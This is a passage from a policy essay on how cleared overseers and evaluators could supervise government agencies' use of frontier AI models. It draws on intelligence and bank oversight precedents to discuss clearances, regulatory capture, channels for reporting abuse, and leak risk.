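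One early review concerned the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA. The establishment removes Canadians' names from its intelligence reports but can reveal them to other departments on request. The reviewers found that it had approved 99% of such requests, although 28% of those in their sample lacked sufficient justification. Outsiders could not have gathered this evidence. But the reviewers could only recommend changes, and in later annual reports they complained about slow and limited access to the establishment's files, which they had a legal right to see. An AI oversight board might face a similar problem if it needed to search all of an agency's logs but had to request each one.

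### Who controls the clearance

An agency can block an overseer's work by refusing or withdrawing a clearance. In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate whether government lawyers had acted properly in approving the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. President Bush personally refused its investigators the clearances they needed, and the office closed the inquiry. The office reopened it the following year after he changed his mind.

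Judges and members of Congress can read classified information without the ordinary clearance process. Congress could extend this exemption to a legislative AI board by letting a bipartisan committee decide, after FBI background checks, who may work there. A president would probably object, citing *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which traced control over clearances to the president's role as commander in chief. But the Supreme Court also said in *Egan* that judges should hesitate to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress has some authority over clearances.

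Even then, an agency could withhold its files, so the law would need to give the board an enforceable right to particular records. A more modest reform would keep an overseer's clearance in force during an appeal, unless a judge agreed that the danger was urgent.

### Sharing the agency's outlook

Overseers who spend years with the people they supervise may come to share their views. Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for his evaluators, but those supervisors have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision. He found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, and one interviewee said this deference had set in within three weeks.

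In 2014, Members of Parliament asked Mark Waller, a part-time British commissioner, how he had satisfied himself that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was not breaking the law in the ways newspapers had alleged. He said he had gone there and asked a senior official. The official may have told him the truth, but Waller had few staff to help him check.

A single fixed term would help, because an overseer who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the appointment. The renewable terms in Britain and Canada are weaker in this respect. Congress could also impose a two-year ban on evaluators taking jobs at labs they have examined. This would make hiring evaluators harder, since the people best able to find faults in a frontier model are often those the labs most want to employ.

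### Finding abuse with nobody to tell

Suppose a cleared evaluator finds that an agency has removed a model's safeguards and is using the model on Americans' messages without legal authority. Like a cleared tester on the lab's own staff, she could tell only a few people, and the cleared executives among them may want to keep the contract. She could go to an inspector general, but she should not have to find out about that option on her own.

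The law that gives an overseer access should name people outside the agency she may report to, such as the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees. It should also let her go to a judge if someone blocks her. A judge could suspend an unlawful use, which neither the overseer nor a committee chair could do alone.

Mandatory public summaries would put some pressure on everyone involved. Since 2015, officials have had to review the surveillance court's most significant opinions for release, and publish a summary if they must withhold the whole text. The 2018 FBI ruling became public about a year after Boasberg issued it. An AI overseer could publish how many projects it examined, how many broke the law or failed tests, and how many of its recommendations the agency rejected. If the agency could edit the summary, the overseer should at least be able to state that it disagreed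 with the cuts.

### The risk from each added reader

Every cleared overseer is one more person a foreign spy could bribe, threaten or hack, and evaluators with employee-like access could see far more than a committee member hears in a briefing. Overseers are also not always careful. James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's longtime security director, admitted in 2018 that he had lied to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

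Limiting what each overseer can take away is a better answer to the risk of leaks than arguing that overseers leak less than agency staff. An evaluator can test a model on the lab's machines without being able to copy its weights, and a director can judge a contract without seeing the intercepted messages. The best-known recent leakers, such as Edward Snowden, worked in the agencies themselves, but agencies employ far more people than watchdogs do, so this does not prove that overseers are safer.

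Keeping each team of evaluators at one lab would limit how much a single spy could reveal, but it would also give the team more time to adopt the lab's outlook. Moving evaluators every two years and ending their old access when they leave seems a reasonable compromise, although they could still reveal what they remember from earlier labs.
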